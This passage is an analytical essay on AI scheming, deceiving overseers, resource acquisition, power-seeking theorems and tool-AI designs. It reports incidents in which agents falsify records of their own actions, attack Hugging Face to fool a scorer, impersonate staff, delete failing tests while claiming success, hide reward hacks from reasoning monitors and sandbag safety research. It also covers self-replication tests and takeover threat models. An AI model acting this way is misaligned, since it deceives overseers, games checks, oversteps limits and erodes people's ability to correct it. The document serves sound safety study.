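- The capability to mislead overseers is the ability to work out what supervisors will believe after seeing something, and to get them to believe something false.
- The disposition to mislead overseers is a tendency to use that ability, for whatever reason.
- Scheming is misleading overseers in the service of a long-term aim.

Carlsmith uses "scheming" a little more narrowly. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he applies it to AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. An AI that games its training only to get a high reward on the current task is not a schemer in his sense. A schemer might do nothing wrong for a long time, because doing its job well gets people to trust it with more.

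Working around an obstacle is different from all of these, although it can lead to them. Suppose an agent needs sales figures from a database it isn't allowed to open. It could find the same figures in a published report, use a password left in a file, or tell the administrator that its manager had approved access. Using the report is merely resourceful. Using the password breaks a rule but need not mislead anyone. Lying to the administrator is planning against an overseer. The agent might do any of the three just to finish the task, and have no further interest in the database once it had the figures. So an AI doesn't need long-term goals to deceive its supervisors, and training that rewards finished tasks could be enough to teach it to.

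### Whether hard tasks require it

No plausible transformative task consists of deceiving one's supervisors, so such a task could at most require the ability to deceive them. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversations, Yudkowsky considers whether people could build an AI that is superhuman at designing nanomachines but not at understanding and manipulating humans. He answers, "Perhaps, but not by default," and says he doesn't know how to do it. One of the miracles he considers more plausible is that training might combine enough shallow patterns to make a nanoengineer that never learns generally enough to grasp the big picture with humans in it.

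His account of human evolution makes the opposite outcome seem natural, because it holds that people could scheme before they could do science. In this account, once our ancestors were competing to outwit one another, selection favoured the ability to model other people. They could then turn that ability on themselves, and the resulting self-reflection did much to make human intelligence general. This history may not repeat itself in an AI that learns chemistry from laboratory data, since it has no rivals to outwit, but an AI that learns from human writing is exposed to many examples of lying.

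An AI that automates most scientific research would probably be able to plan against its overseers. It would have to explain its results to people, and explaining them well requires predicting what readers will conclude. The same ability would help it mislead them. An AI specialised in protein design never has to make such predictions.

An AI's disposition to plan against its overseers is more likely to come from its training than from its task. An AI that has learned to pursue high ratings has a reason to mislead the rater whenever that is easier than doing the work.

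### The 99% and the 1%

Ngo and Yudkowsky's best-known exchange about planning against overseers began with a hypothetical planner, a system that writes plans for imagined situations. Ngo suggested training it to minimize the adversarial component of its plans, meaning whatever works against the people who carry them out. He granted that this component isn't different in kind from the cooperative one and that the two can't be separated, but he thought one could be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts. He said an AI's internals don't divide neatly into a part people consider good and a part they consider bad. For a time machine that produces paperclips, making paperclips and deceiving its operators are both just outputs that end in paperclips.

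Ngo then suggested limiting the agent's output to a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could already build a very safe agent that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that a useful outline has to be one that people couldn't have written themselves, and that the danger is in how much the AI had to understand about the world to come up with it.

Ngo accepted that for extremely advanced systems, we have to reason mainly from the work they do, since we can say little about how they do it. But he was asking only about systems intelligent enough to plan and do research beyond human ability, and whether people could tilt such a system towards 99% work on the problem and 1% manipulation of the people who carry out the plan. He said the two needn't be basic categories for the AI. Moving around and thinking aren't fundamentally different kinds of action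 for humans either, but evolution has still produced a significant internal split between them, and training might do something similar.

Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators. To be safe, he argued, the system would have to spend so little of its thinking this way that it never completed the thought that some action would kill them.

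Ngo's argument about the split is more convincing. The time machine example can't show that a trained network lacks internal specialisation, because a time machine has no internals, and Yudkowsky had already agreed that the visual cortex works quite differently from the rest of a cat. But Ngo's argument also requires the split to last. If manipulation rarely helped during training, the system may spend little time on it then but much more when it faces a problem where manipulation does help.

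Whether 1% is lethal depends on how strong the system is. Let E be the total effort the system puts into a problem, p the share it spends trying to get past its overseers, and k the effort needed to find a way past them. The system finds one if p × E is at least k. Suppose k is 10 years of expert thought. If the system does the equivalent of 100 years of expert thought, 1% is one year, which isn't enough. If it does 10,000 years' worth, 1% is 100 years, ten times what it needs, so p would have to stay below 0.1% for it to fail.

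Ngo and Yudkowsky had different values of E in mind. Ngo said afterwards that Yudkowsky had seemed to be thinking about significantly more advanced AIs than Ngo was. Yudkowsky thought an AI must be noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering to carry out a large enough pivotal act. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people he could find and doing it without AI. He also expected E to rise quickly, with less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that destroys the world if somebody turns it up, for example by running it on more chips. But he said an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, could produce some useful outputs and would probably not destroy the world.

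Ngo hoped that lesser feats might be enough. One was monitoring AI projects closely enough that the US and China could work on a joint project without each worrying that the other was secretly racing. Another was producing evidence of the danger that would frighten leaders into slowing AI development. He expected Yudkowsky to say neither was pivotal enough. But minimal transformative AI only has to do the easiest transformative task, which may take much less effort than a pivotal act, so Ngo's argument is stronger against the necessity claim than it was in the debate about saving the world.

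The value of k also varies with the task. An AI that can design nanomachines already knows most of what it needs to kill its operators, so it would need little more thought to plan how. Designing a fusion reactor teaches an AI almost nothing about the people who will check the design. Ngo's second suggestion may be worse in this respect than it looks, because an AI that can frighten world leaders with good arguments can probably also frighten them with bad ones.

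Yudkowsky's reply also replaced "trying to manipulate" with "thinking about how to kill". An engineer who designs a dangerous machine should think about how it could kill its operators, to prevent that. Three days earlier, Yudkowsky had guessed that the first workable alignment method would be 98% telling the AI not to think about dangerous topics and 2% having it think about one without coming up with a strategy that kills us. So he accepts that a small share of dangerous thinking can be survivable. The 1% is lethal if the system would act on the result, and the capability alone doesn't show that it would.

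### Agents that wanted to pass

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

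Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon found other ways to get the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, not to steal answers. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small and fairly obvious tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never people.

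This is strong evidence of capability, because the agents predicted what a checker would look for and began preparing something false for it to find. It is also evidence of a disposition, since the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. But the scorer is a program the overseers use, not an overseer itself. Fooling it would have given OpenAI false scores, though the agents don't seem to have cared what anyone at OpenAI believed.

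The evidence about scheming is weaker. The agents' projects lasted for days and outlived some of the agents. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so they weren't just trying to finish what OpenAI had assigned them. But the group still shared the aim of passing the evaluation, and the agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and worried that its summaries were too charitable to the agents.

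Cotra, one of the investigators, was much more alarmed than this might suggest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. The methods they worked on affected the same records that people read, and falsified entries ended up in the investigators' own data. Yudkowsky's analogy fits this case well, since fooling an automated checker and fooling a human one look about as similar as driving red and blue cars. Cotra thinks that another increase of this size in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to try to keep a hidden deployment running inside the company, which would be scheming.

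A commenter on her post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information helped. That fits most of what the agents did, apart from the sacrifices they made for one another. It isn't very reassuring, though, because hiding something that people are looking for may help with the next hard task.

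### Getting past restrictions and people

Other incidents involved less planning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Working around a restriction shows a disposition to treat limits as obstacles, which is how Soares feared an AI would treat attempts to shut it down. On its own, it doesn't show an intention to mislead anyone or an aim beyond the task.

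In an outside test, agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon did lie to people. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to benchmark questions that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents tried to get into the real website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark. They also sent its staff 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch employees or engineers. When the researchers moved the test to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one.

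Those agents misled people without being told to. But they lied to outsiders who had something the agents wanted, not to their supervisors. They had also been told never to give up, which ruled out the honest response of reporting that the answers didn't exist. The test is therefore better evidence of what these agents do under extreme pressure to finish than of how they treat their supervisors.

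Ordinary use is a better place to look for the disposition, because nobody has designed the situation to elicit it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Somebody who supervises 50 sessions a week would therefore see about one severe misrepresentation a week. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. It misled the user supervising its work, which is closer to planning against an overseer than anything Claude or Gemini did on those websites, though its apparent aim was only to look finished.

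### Tests for sabotage

A schemer has a reason to sabotage safety monitoring even when this doesn't help with its current task, so a developer can test for scheming by giving a model a tempting chance to sabotage the monitoring. If the model doesn't take it, this is evidence against a disposition to sabotage and some evidence against scheming, but it isn't evidence about whether the model is capable of sabotage.

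The evidence is weaker if the model recognised the tests. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model that sabotages 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing none in 1,000 tests. At that rate, a million real tasks would include about 3,000 cases of sabotage.

Developers also read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a training accident at Google shows how this can fail. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's account of a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that developers didn't intend) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share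 of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks themselves rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

A model can hide shortcuts from its overseers without planning to. If training penalises talk of shortcuts more effectively than it penalises shortcuts, it can produce a model that takes them without mentioning them in its reasoning. A supervisor who reads that reasoning is misled whether or not the model planned this, and clean reasoning becomes weaker evidence that a model has no disposition to deceive.

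SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026) reports a more troubling result about OpenAI's model. It contains two AI-written summaries of an OpenAI report, so its details are less reliable than the report itself. According to the summaries, the model did about 40% worse on tasks framed as safety research than on those framed as AI capabilities work. It invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked, and the systems that monitor its reasoning did not detect this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning.

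Trying too hard to finish a task can't explain this, because the model was failing to finish tasks it could do, and it doesn't look like an attempt to score well either. An AI-written critique that SnipVote prints alongside the summaries faults one of them for leaving out a link between the gap and unspoken ethical doubt. If that link is real, the behaviour was a covert refusal and not a bid for power, so it would fall outside Carlsmith's definition of scheming. But it would still be planning against overseers, in the work that Ngo hoped early AI would do. If a company used such a model for both safety and capabilities research, the model would finish about 60 safety tasks for every 100 capabilities tasks of similar difficulty, and the company might conclude that safety research was harder.

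## Autonomous resource acquisition

An AI that secretly does poor work on safety research misleads its overseers but gains no money, computing power or access. Acquiring those things takes something more. A charity's treasurer, for example, will steal from it only if she has a motive such as debt, understands the accounts well enough to hide a transfer, and works with a bank that accepts her signature alone.

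An AI has a reason to gather resources if doing so would serve its aims better than leaving them alone. It has the ability if it could, for instance, pass an identity check, rent a server and copy itself onto it. It has the opportunity if it has the logins, permissions and network connection to start. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction between what an AI can do and what people permit it to do. They add that extra resources can become useful even to a system that doesn't value them for their own sake, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

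### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument that AIs will have a reason to acquire resources goes back to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. The argument, called instrumental convergence, is that some things help with nearly any goal, so a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: staying alive, protecting one's goals from change, gaining resources and information, thinking better and keeping options open. Tarsney suggests that many or all of these are forms of power. Even a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has some reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a more extreme case, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet,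 and everyone on it, into computers.

According to the argument, someone who has no idea what an agent is trying to do could still predict some of the things it will go after. This appeals to people who expect to know little about the goals of future systems, but critics think the argument claims too much from so little information.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. A very small decision tree shows how their reasoning works. An agent chooses between two actions, and then stays wherever it ends up:

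- If it switches itself off, it stays off.
- If it stays on, it can go to the library or to the garden.

The agent's goal is defined by a reward for each of the three end states. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, in an unknown order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, so switching off is best in those two and staying on is best in the other four. The count is the same for any three different rewards. If the agent could reach ten places by staying on instead of two, staying on would be best in 10 out of every 11 assignments.

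Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which is roughly that if the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many assignments of rewards as the second. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from there. In their example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A room with two states has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better one. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power in this sense.

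The tendency comes from the shape of the tree, so the argument doesn't assume that the agent fears death or enjoys control. But the theorems are about optimal behaviour, which gets the highest possible reward, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to the behaviour that systems actually learn. They also make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

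### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. He argues that it gives little support to the argument that AI will take power from humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
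- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in a catastrophic way.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

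He thinks the theorems support something closer to Goal Pursuit, and only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power is also very broad. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them. If an agent values being off above all else, switching itself off gives it the most power.

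Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also criticizes the counting. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If ten such states replaced "off" in the small tree above, there would be 12 end states, and entering Dreamland would be best in 10 of 12 assignments, compared with 1 in 3 for "off". Either this would keep AIs out of trouble, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same and treat them as one, in which case counting states doesn't predict what the agent will do.

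A defender could answer that the count should include only differences that an AI's goals might be about. An AI that wants to build bridges doesn't care which sheep it counts, whereas the outside world contains a huge number of places for bridges. This preserves the conclusion for AIs that care about the world, but it assumes something about their goals. The theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption.

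Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on randomly chosen ones. A passer-by could help an old lady across the road, insult her, mug her or murder her. If these four acts were given random rewards, helping would be the best option only a quarter of the time, but nobody concludes that three quarters of passers-by are dangerous. People's values are far from random, and so are those of AIs whose designers are trying to make them behave well. To move from a claim about most goals to a claim about most AIs, one has to argue that training could easily have produced one of the bad goals.

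This objection is strong against the theorems alone, but weaker against people who have separate evidence that training produces unintended goals. Thorstad replies that the known examples come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will behave at work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 joined the attack even though they had realised it was unethical. Their conduct was still very far from trying to disempower humanity.

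An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. It divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent cares about what happens in a region by at most an amount c (say, 5), and could gain more than c (say, 8) by using that region's resources elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask readers to imagine humans living in such a region. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising and compares it to grinding up coffee beans, which he cares little about. He points out that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, and that if they give the human region a high weight, the agent will move resources towards people. The theorem therefore leaves open whether designers can reliably set that weight in a learned system.

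Tarsney takes a position between Thorstad and the people Thorstad criticises. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and models ignorance about its goals by assigning values to outcomes at random. Under those assumptions he concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. An agent might have to choose between controlling a shipping company and controlling a newspaper. Neither gives it everything the other does, so without knowing its goals it is unclear which would give it more power. Predictions are better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since total control would include nearly everything any other option offers.

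### When a reason is strong enough

Carlsmith also treats near-absolute power as the special case in his 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power. He thinks that people, including himself in earlier work, have been too vague about instrumental convergence. An AI may have *some* incentive to seek power and still have a better option.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that she values keeping her job at 50, success at 80 and failure at 0, and that she subtracts 10 for having to lie and steal, whether or not she succeeds. Trying has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30, which is less than 50, so she keeps working. Stealing would look better only if her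 chance of success were above 75%. If she valued her job at 75, she would never steal, because even certain success would give only 70.

Much of the older literature describes a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such an AI hardly has to consider failure, and if it dislikes one route, it can choose another. Its decision then depends only on whether it would prefer having taken over to its best alternative, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to motivate takeover. Carlsmith argues that when takeover is not this easy, one has to look closely at the AI's options and motives, and that people have tended to neglect this.

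This matters for minimal transformative AI because the weakest system that can do the work is also the least likely to be able to take over easily. Carlsmith also expects that by the time a superintelligence exists, people will have used somewhat weaker AIs to strengthen cybersecurity and to test the monitoring around the superintelligence. He is much less optimistic about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which people depend on many powerful AIs to keep one another in check. Those AIs might join forces, or each might separately stop working for the people who instruct it.

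The same reasoning gives a different answer for small gains. An agent whose job is running slowly might find an idle server that it isn't supposed to use. It could probably use the server successfully, would lose little if caught, and would benefit at once. This might take only minutes, whereas Carlsmith notes that many ordinary tasks end too soon for large-scale power-seeking to be worthwhile. So agents could often have good enough reason to take a little extra computing power well before any of them has good enough reason to attempt a takeover. Evidence of such small acquisitions would be useful, but it wouldn't show much about the larger kind.

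### Tests of the ability

Developers and governments test whether models could acquire resources and keep themselves running without help. OpenAI published its results for GPT-4o in the model's August 2024 system card. The tasks included loading an open-source language model through a cloud account and building software to help with fraud, and some versions came with hints. GPT-4o completed some steps but scored 0% across 100 trials.

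The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows how fast this changed. The institute's benchmark, RepliBench, contains 20 evaluations of skills that a model would need in order to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks of a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. (These tests aren't the same as OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable.)

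The five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access to them. To spread, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete them all about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). At 90% per stage, it would do so about 66% of the time. Moderate progress on the weakest stages could therefore raise the overall chance quickly. This calculation leaves out detection, which would make success harder, and the institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

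Those results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do, since models now complete far longer tasks. A model can also score badly on purpose. The institute confirmed that models can do this when told to, and can do it subtly. It found no models reasoning about underperforming on their own initiative in over 2,700 transcripts of its past tests, although its monitors could have missed some. High scores are therefore more reliable evidence of what a model can do than low scores are of what it can't.

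The evaluators supply the goal, so the tests measure only what a model can do. As of December 2025, the institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself.

### Access that people hand over

An AI's opportunity to gain resources depends largely on its users. The UK AI Security Institute sorted more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to financial tools into five levels, based on how much they allow a model to do. At the lower levels a model can read and analyse data, and at the highest two it can carry out transactions, such as trades or cryptocurrency transfers. The highest two levels made up a growing share of new interfaces between December 2024 and July 2025, with the sharpest rise in the last month. The study covered only public listings and didn't check whether the tools worked as their makers described, so it can't show how much money AI systems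 control.

The easiest way for an AI to acquire resources is to use access it has already been given. An AI that manages a portfolio has a login, so it doesn't need to pass an identity check or steal a password. In several of the incidents of 2026, agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, but an ordinary customer may give an agent much more access than those agents took. Banks deal with similar risks from their staff by limiting the size of transfers and requiring a second signature. An AI under the same limits would have the ability to take resources, and perhaps a reason, but would still be in a poor position to do so.

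### Agency as skill at taking over

Ngo's definition of agency emphasizes ability. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he wrote that agency is not far from "having a comparative advantage in taking-over-world style tasks".

Defining agency by the result that people fear makes the danger premise easy to believe, because an AI that is especially good at taking over the world is dangerous almost by definition, at least if it is also strong enough to do transformative science. Only the ability premise remains difficult, and it becomes a question of how good an AI will be at taking over when it first becomes good enough at science.

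Suppose a transformative task requires a science skill of 10 and taking over the world requires a takeover skill of 6, on scales where a capable human scores 1 on both. Let r be the AI's takeover skill divided by its science skill. When the AI first reaches 10 in science, its takeover skill is 10r, so it can take over if r is at least 0.6. An AI with r = 0.8 has a comparative disadvantage at taking over, but it can still do it because its takeover skill is 8. An AI with r = 0.5 can't yet, but if it keeps improving at the same ratio, it will be able to once its science skill reaches 12.

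So a comparative disadvantage at taking over only gives people a period in which the AI is useful and can't yet take over. In this example, that period ends after a 20% improvement. Ngo accepted that his reasoning stops being useful once systems are so general that they can take over easily even if that isn't what they are best at, but he asked whether it still holds for the first systems that can do a pivotal task. He described Yudkowsky as thinking it doesn't, because Yudkowsky sees intelligence and agency as very strongly linked, which amounts to expecting r to be close to 1 or higher. Ngo was less sure, because evolution selected humans so strongly for agency.

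Ngo pointed out that humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, but another commenter replied that this may only reflect what people were interested in. To measure humans' relative skill at the two, one would have to compare how long each would take if it were humanity's main goal. Comparisons between AIs would have the same problem, because companies train models hard on mathematics and don't train them to seize power. The order in which the abilities appear therefore depends partly on what companies choose to train.

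The level that a takeover requires, 6 in the example, isn't fixed either. Better security would raise it, and giving AIs more access would lower it. No test measures all of this skill, although RepliBench measures parts of it. The definition covers only ability, so an AI with a high r might have no wish to take over anything.

### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo replaced "cure cancer" in Wentworth's argument with nine tasks, labelled A to I, from an earlier comment on the same post. He wanted to know what makes the harder ones dangerous if chess is safe. One approach is to ask what resources each task requires and whether acquiring them is part of the task.

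| Task | What it requires | Is gaining resources part of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Beat a chess grandmaster | computing power | no |
| B. Write a Shakespeare-level poem | computing power | no |
| C. Solve the Riemann hypothesis | computing power, perhaps a great deal | no |
| D. Found a billion-dollar company | capital, staff, customers | yes |
| E. Cure cancer | laboratories, patients, money | not if others supply them |
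| F. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | the same as D, on a much larger scale | yes |
| G. Take over the USA | control of a government | yes |
| H. Solve the alignment problem | computing power, experiments | not if others supply them |
| I. Take over the galaxy | nearly everything | yes |

The answers don't split the list at a single point. Building a company or conquering territory consists largely of gaining resources. Curing cancer may be harder than founding a billion-dollar company, but a hospital and a drug company could give an AI everything it needs to find a cure.

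The commenter DaemonicSigil proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it. Founding a large company is hard and closely tied to the real world, but a specialised algorithm that trades shares extremely well might build a billion-dollar company without being dangerous. If the company also had to sell a real product in an industry full of competitors, DaemonicSigil thought that only a dangerous algorithm could succeed, because outwitting competitors isn't far from outwitting people in general. Ngo asked why the line should fall there, and not at tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold.

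Resources can also be a shortcut in tasks that don't require them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz observed that a person who had to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and that someone who had to beat the best program would start gathering resources. Another commenter thought an AI might find it easier to manipulate people into praising a poem than to write a great one. A third suggested that the easiest way to found a billion-dollar company is to build a modest software company and then cause hyperinflation.

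Every task on the list, including chess, has shortcuts like these. Whether an AI takes them depends on what it has access to, how its developers score it and whether it has a good enough reason. So the shortcuts don't explain what is special about the harder tasks, which is why Ngo didn't think that misbehaviour by a highly agentic AI answered his question.

Tasks D, F, G and I make the ability premise true, because they require an AI to be good at gaining resources. But autonomous resource acquisition also means gaining them without being asked. An AI that raises money from investors because its owners asked it to found a company is following instructions. It would be acquiring resources autonomously if it also opened an account that the owners didn't know about. The ability is the same in both cases, so an AI could do these tasks without being disposed to acquire resources unasked.

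Pivotal acts resemble the conquests on the list more than they resemble curing cancer. An AI that melts every GPU in the world has to gain control over other people's property, because the purpose is to stop them from using it. People who believe that only a pivotal act would be enough will therefore see seizing power as part of the task, unlike people who have new medicines in mind.

Automating most scientific research is more like curing cancer. Research uses a great deal of money, equipment and computing power, but a university or company can supply them and approve each purchase. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 experiments a week and a person takes five minutes to check each request. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, which two people could nearly manage. At 100,000 experiments a week, checking would take more than 200 people, and the company would be tempted to give the AI a budget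 and let it buy what it needs. The company could instead set a spending limit and check only unusual requests. The AI could then do the research without being free to acquire whatever it likes.

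## Designs that try to remove one kind of agency

Several designs for useful but less agentic AI each remove a different property, much as a spending limit removes one of an AI's ways to gain resources and leaves the rest of its agency alone. Holden Karnofsky's tool AI doesn't act on its own conclusions. The engineer Eric Drexler's AI services share no long-term goal. Limits on memory, or on the length of training tasks, make it harder for an AI to keep up a project. Scientist AI, from the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is meant to have no goals and no stake in the effects of its answers.

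All four designs keep the ability to search, so anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself will think they leave the main danger in place.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces part of the critique, includes his main example, Google Maps. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays them, and he decides whether to follow them.

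*Tools versus agents* quotes his two definitions. Both kinds of AI first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given the available data. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and other high-scoring actions. If the measure is how much human suffering an action prevents, killing everyone would score very well, and so would curing every disease. An agent would take whichever action scored higher, but a tool would show both plans to a person, who could reject the first.

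Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, as people at the Singularity Institute used the word. Their oracle was an AI with goals of its own that answers questions either because people have confined it or because they have managed to give it the goal of answering helpfully. A confined oracle has a reason to get out if the confinement fails, but a tool has no such reason and so does not need to be confined.

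A tool AI protects its user only from plans whose faults the user can see. Calculating which plan to recommend is also the hard part, because the AI has to predict the results of each possible action. If the AI recommends one molecule out of ten million, a doctor can decline to prescribe it but probably can't tell whether the AI's prediction about it is sound.

The essayist Gwern makes a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that tool AIs will be both less economically valuable and less intelligent than agents. In computer security, for example, a defending AI that waits for approval will lose to an attacking AI that doesn't. Tools will be less intelligent because learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which data to look at next, when to consult a database and how long to keep thinking. An AI can learn to make these choices well in the same way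 that it learns to act. Gwern concludes that an AI confined to answering questions will give worse answers.

One reply to Gwern's argument is that tools and agents specialise. Training a model to predict a fixed dataset turns computing power into intelligence very efficiently, so a large non-agentic model can do most of the reasoning while a small agentic layer on top chooses and takes actions. This described the chatbots of 2023 fairly well but describes current models less well, because reinforcement learning has since produced much of their progress in coding and mathematics. But AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, transformed part of biology without choosing its own data or acting on its results. Gwern's argument is therefore better as a forecast about general models than as a claim about every important task.

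*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be made an agent. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for the best plan to reduce infections with the hospital's existing resources. Those resources include the AI, which may be better than anyone on the staff at running the ventilation and the cleaning rota, so the best plan could be to put it in charge of both. The hospital can refuse, or ask only for plans that people carry out, but it then has to accept a worse plan.

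Karnofsky's definitions also assume that developers write the step that comes after the calculation, but in a trained network they don't. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers would prefer. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This shows that a model with the means to act can take initiative nobody asked for. A model that can only print text has far fewer opportunities to do so, although its users may still follow its recommendations.

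### Services without a shared goal

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals, a picture he says began as an idealised model of human decision makers. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including developing new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one of them having a plan for the whole.

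For example, a company could develop a drug by using one service to read the literature, another to propose molecules, a third to predict side effects and a fourth to design the trial. Each would get an input and a budget, return a result and stop. The service that proposes molecules might search extremely well, but nothing in its task depends on whether the drug reaches the market, which is the company's aim.

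This design removes coherent long-term goals from each service, and the AI can still automate a great deal of research. It doesn't stop anyone from also building an agent. Drexler wrote in a later post that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated", a remark quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

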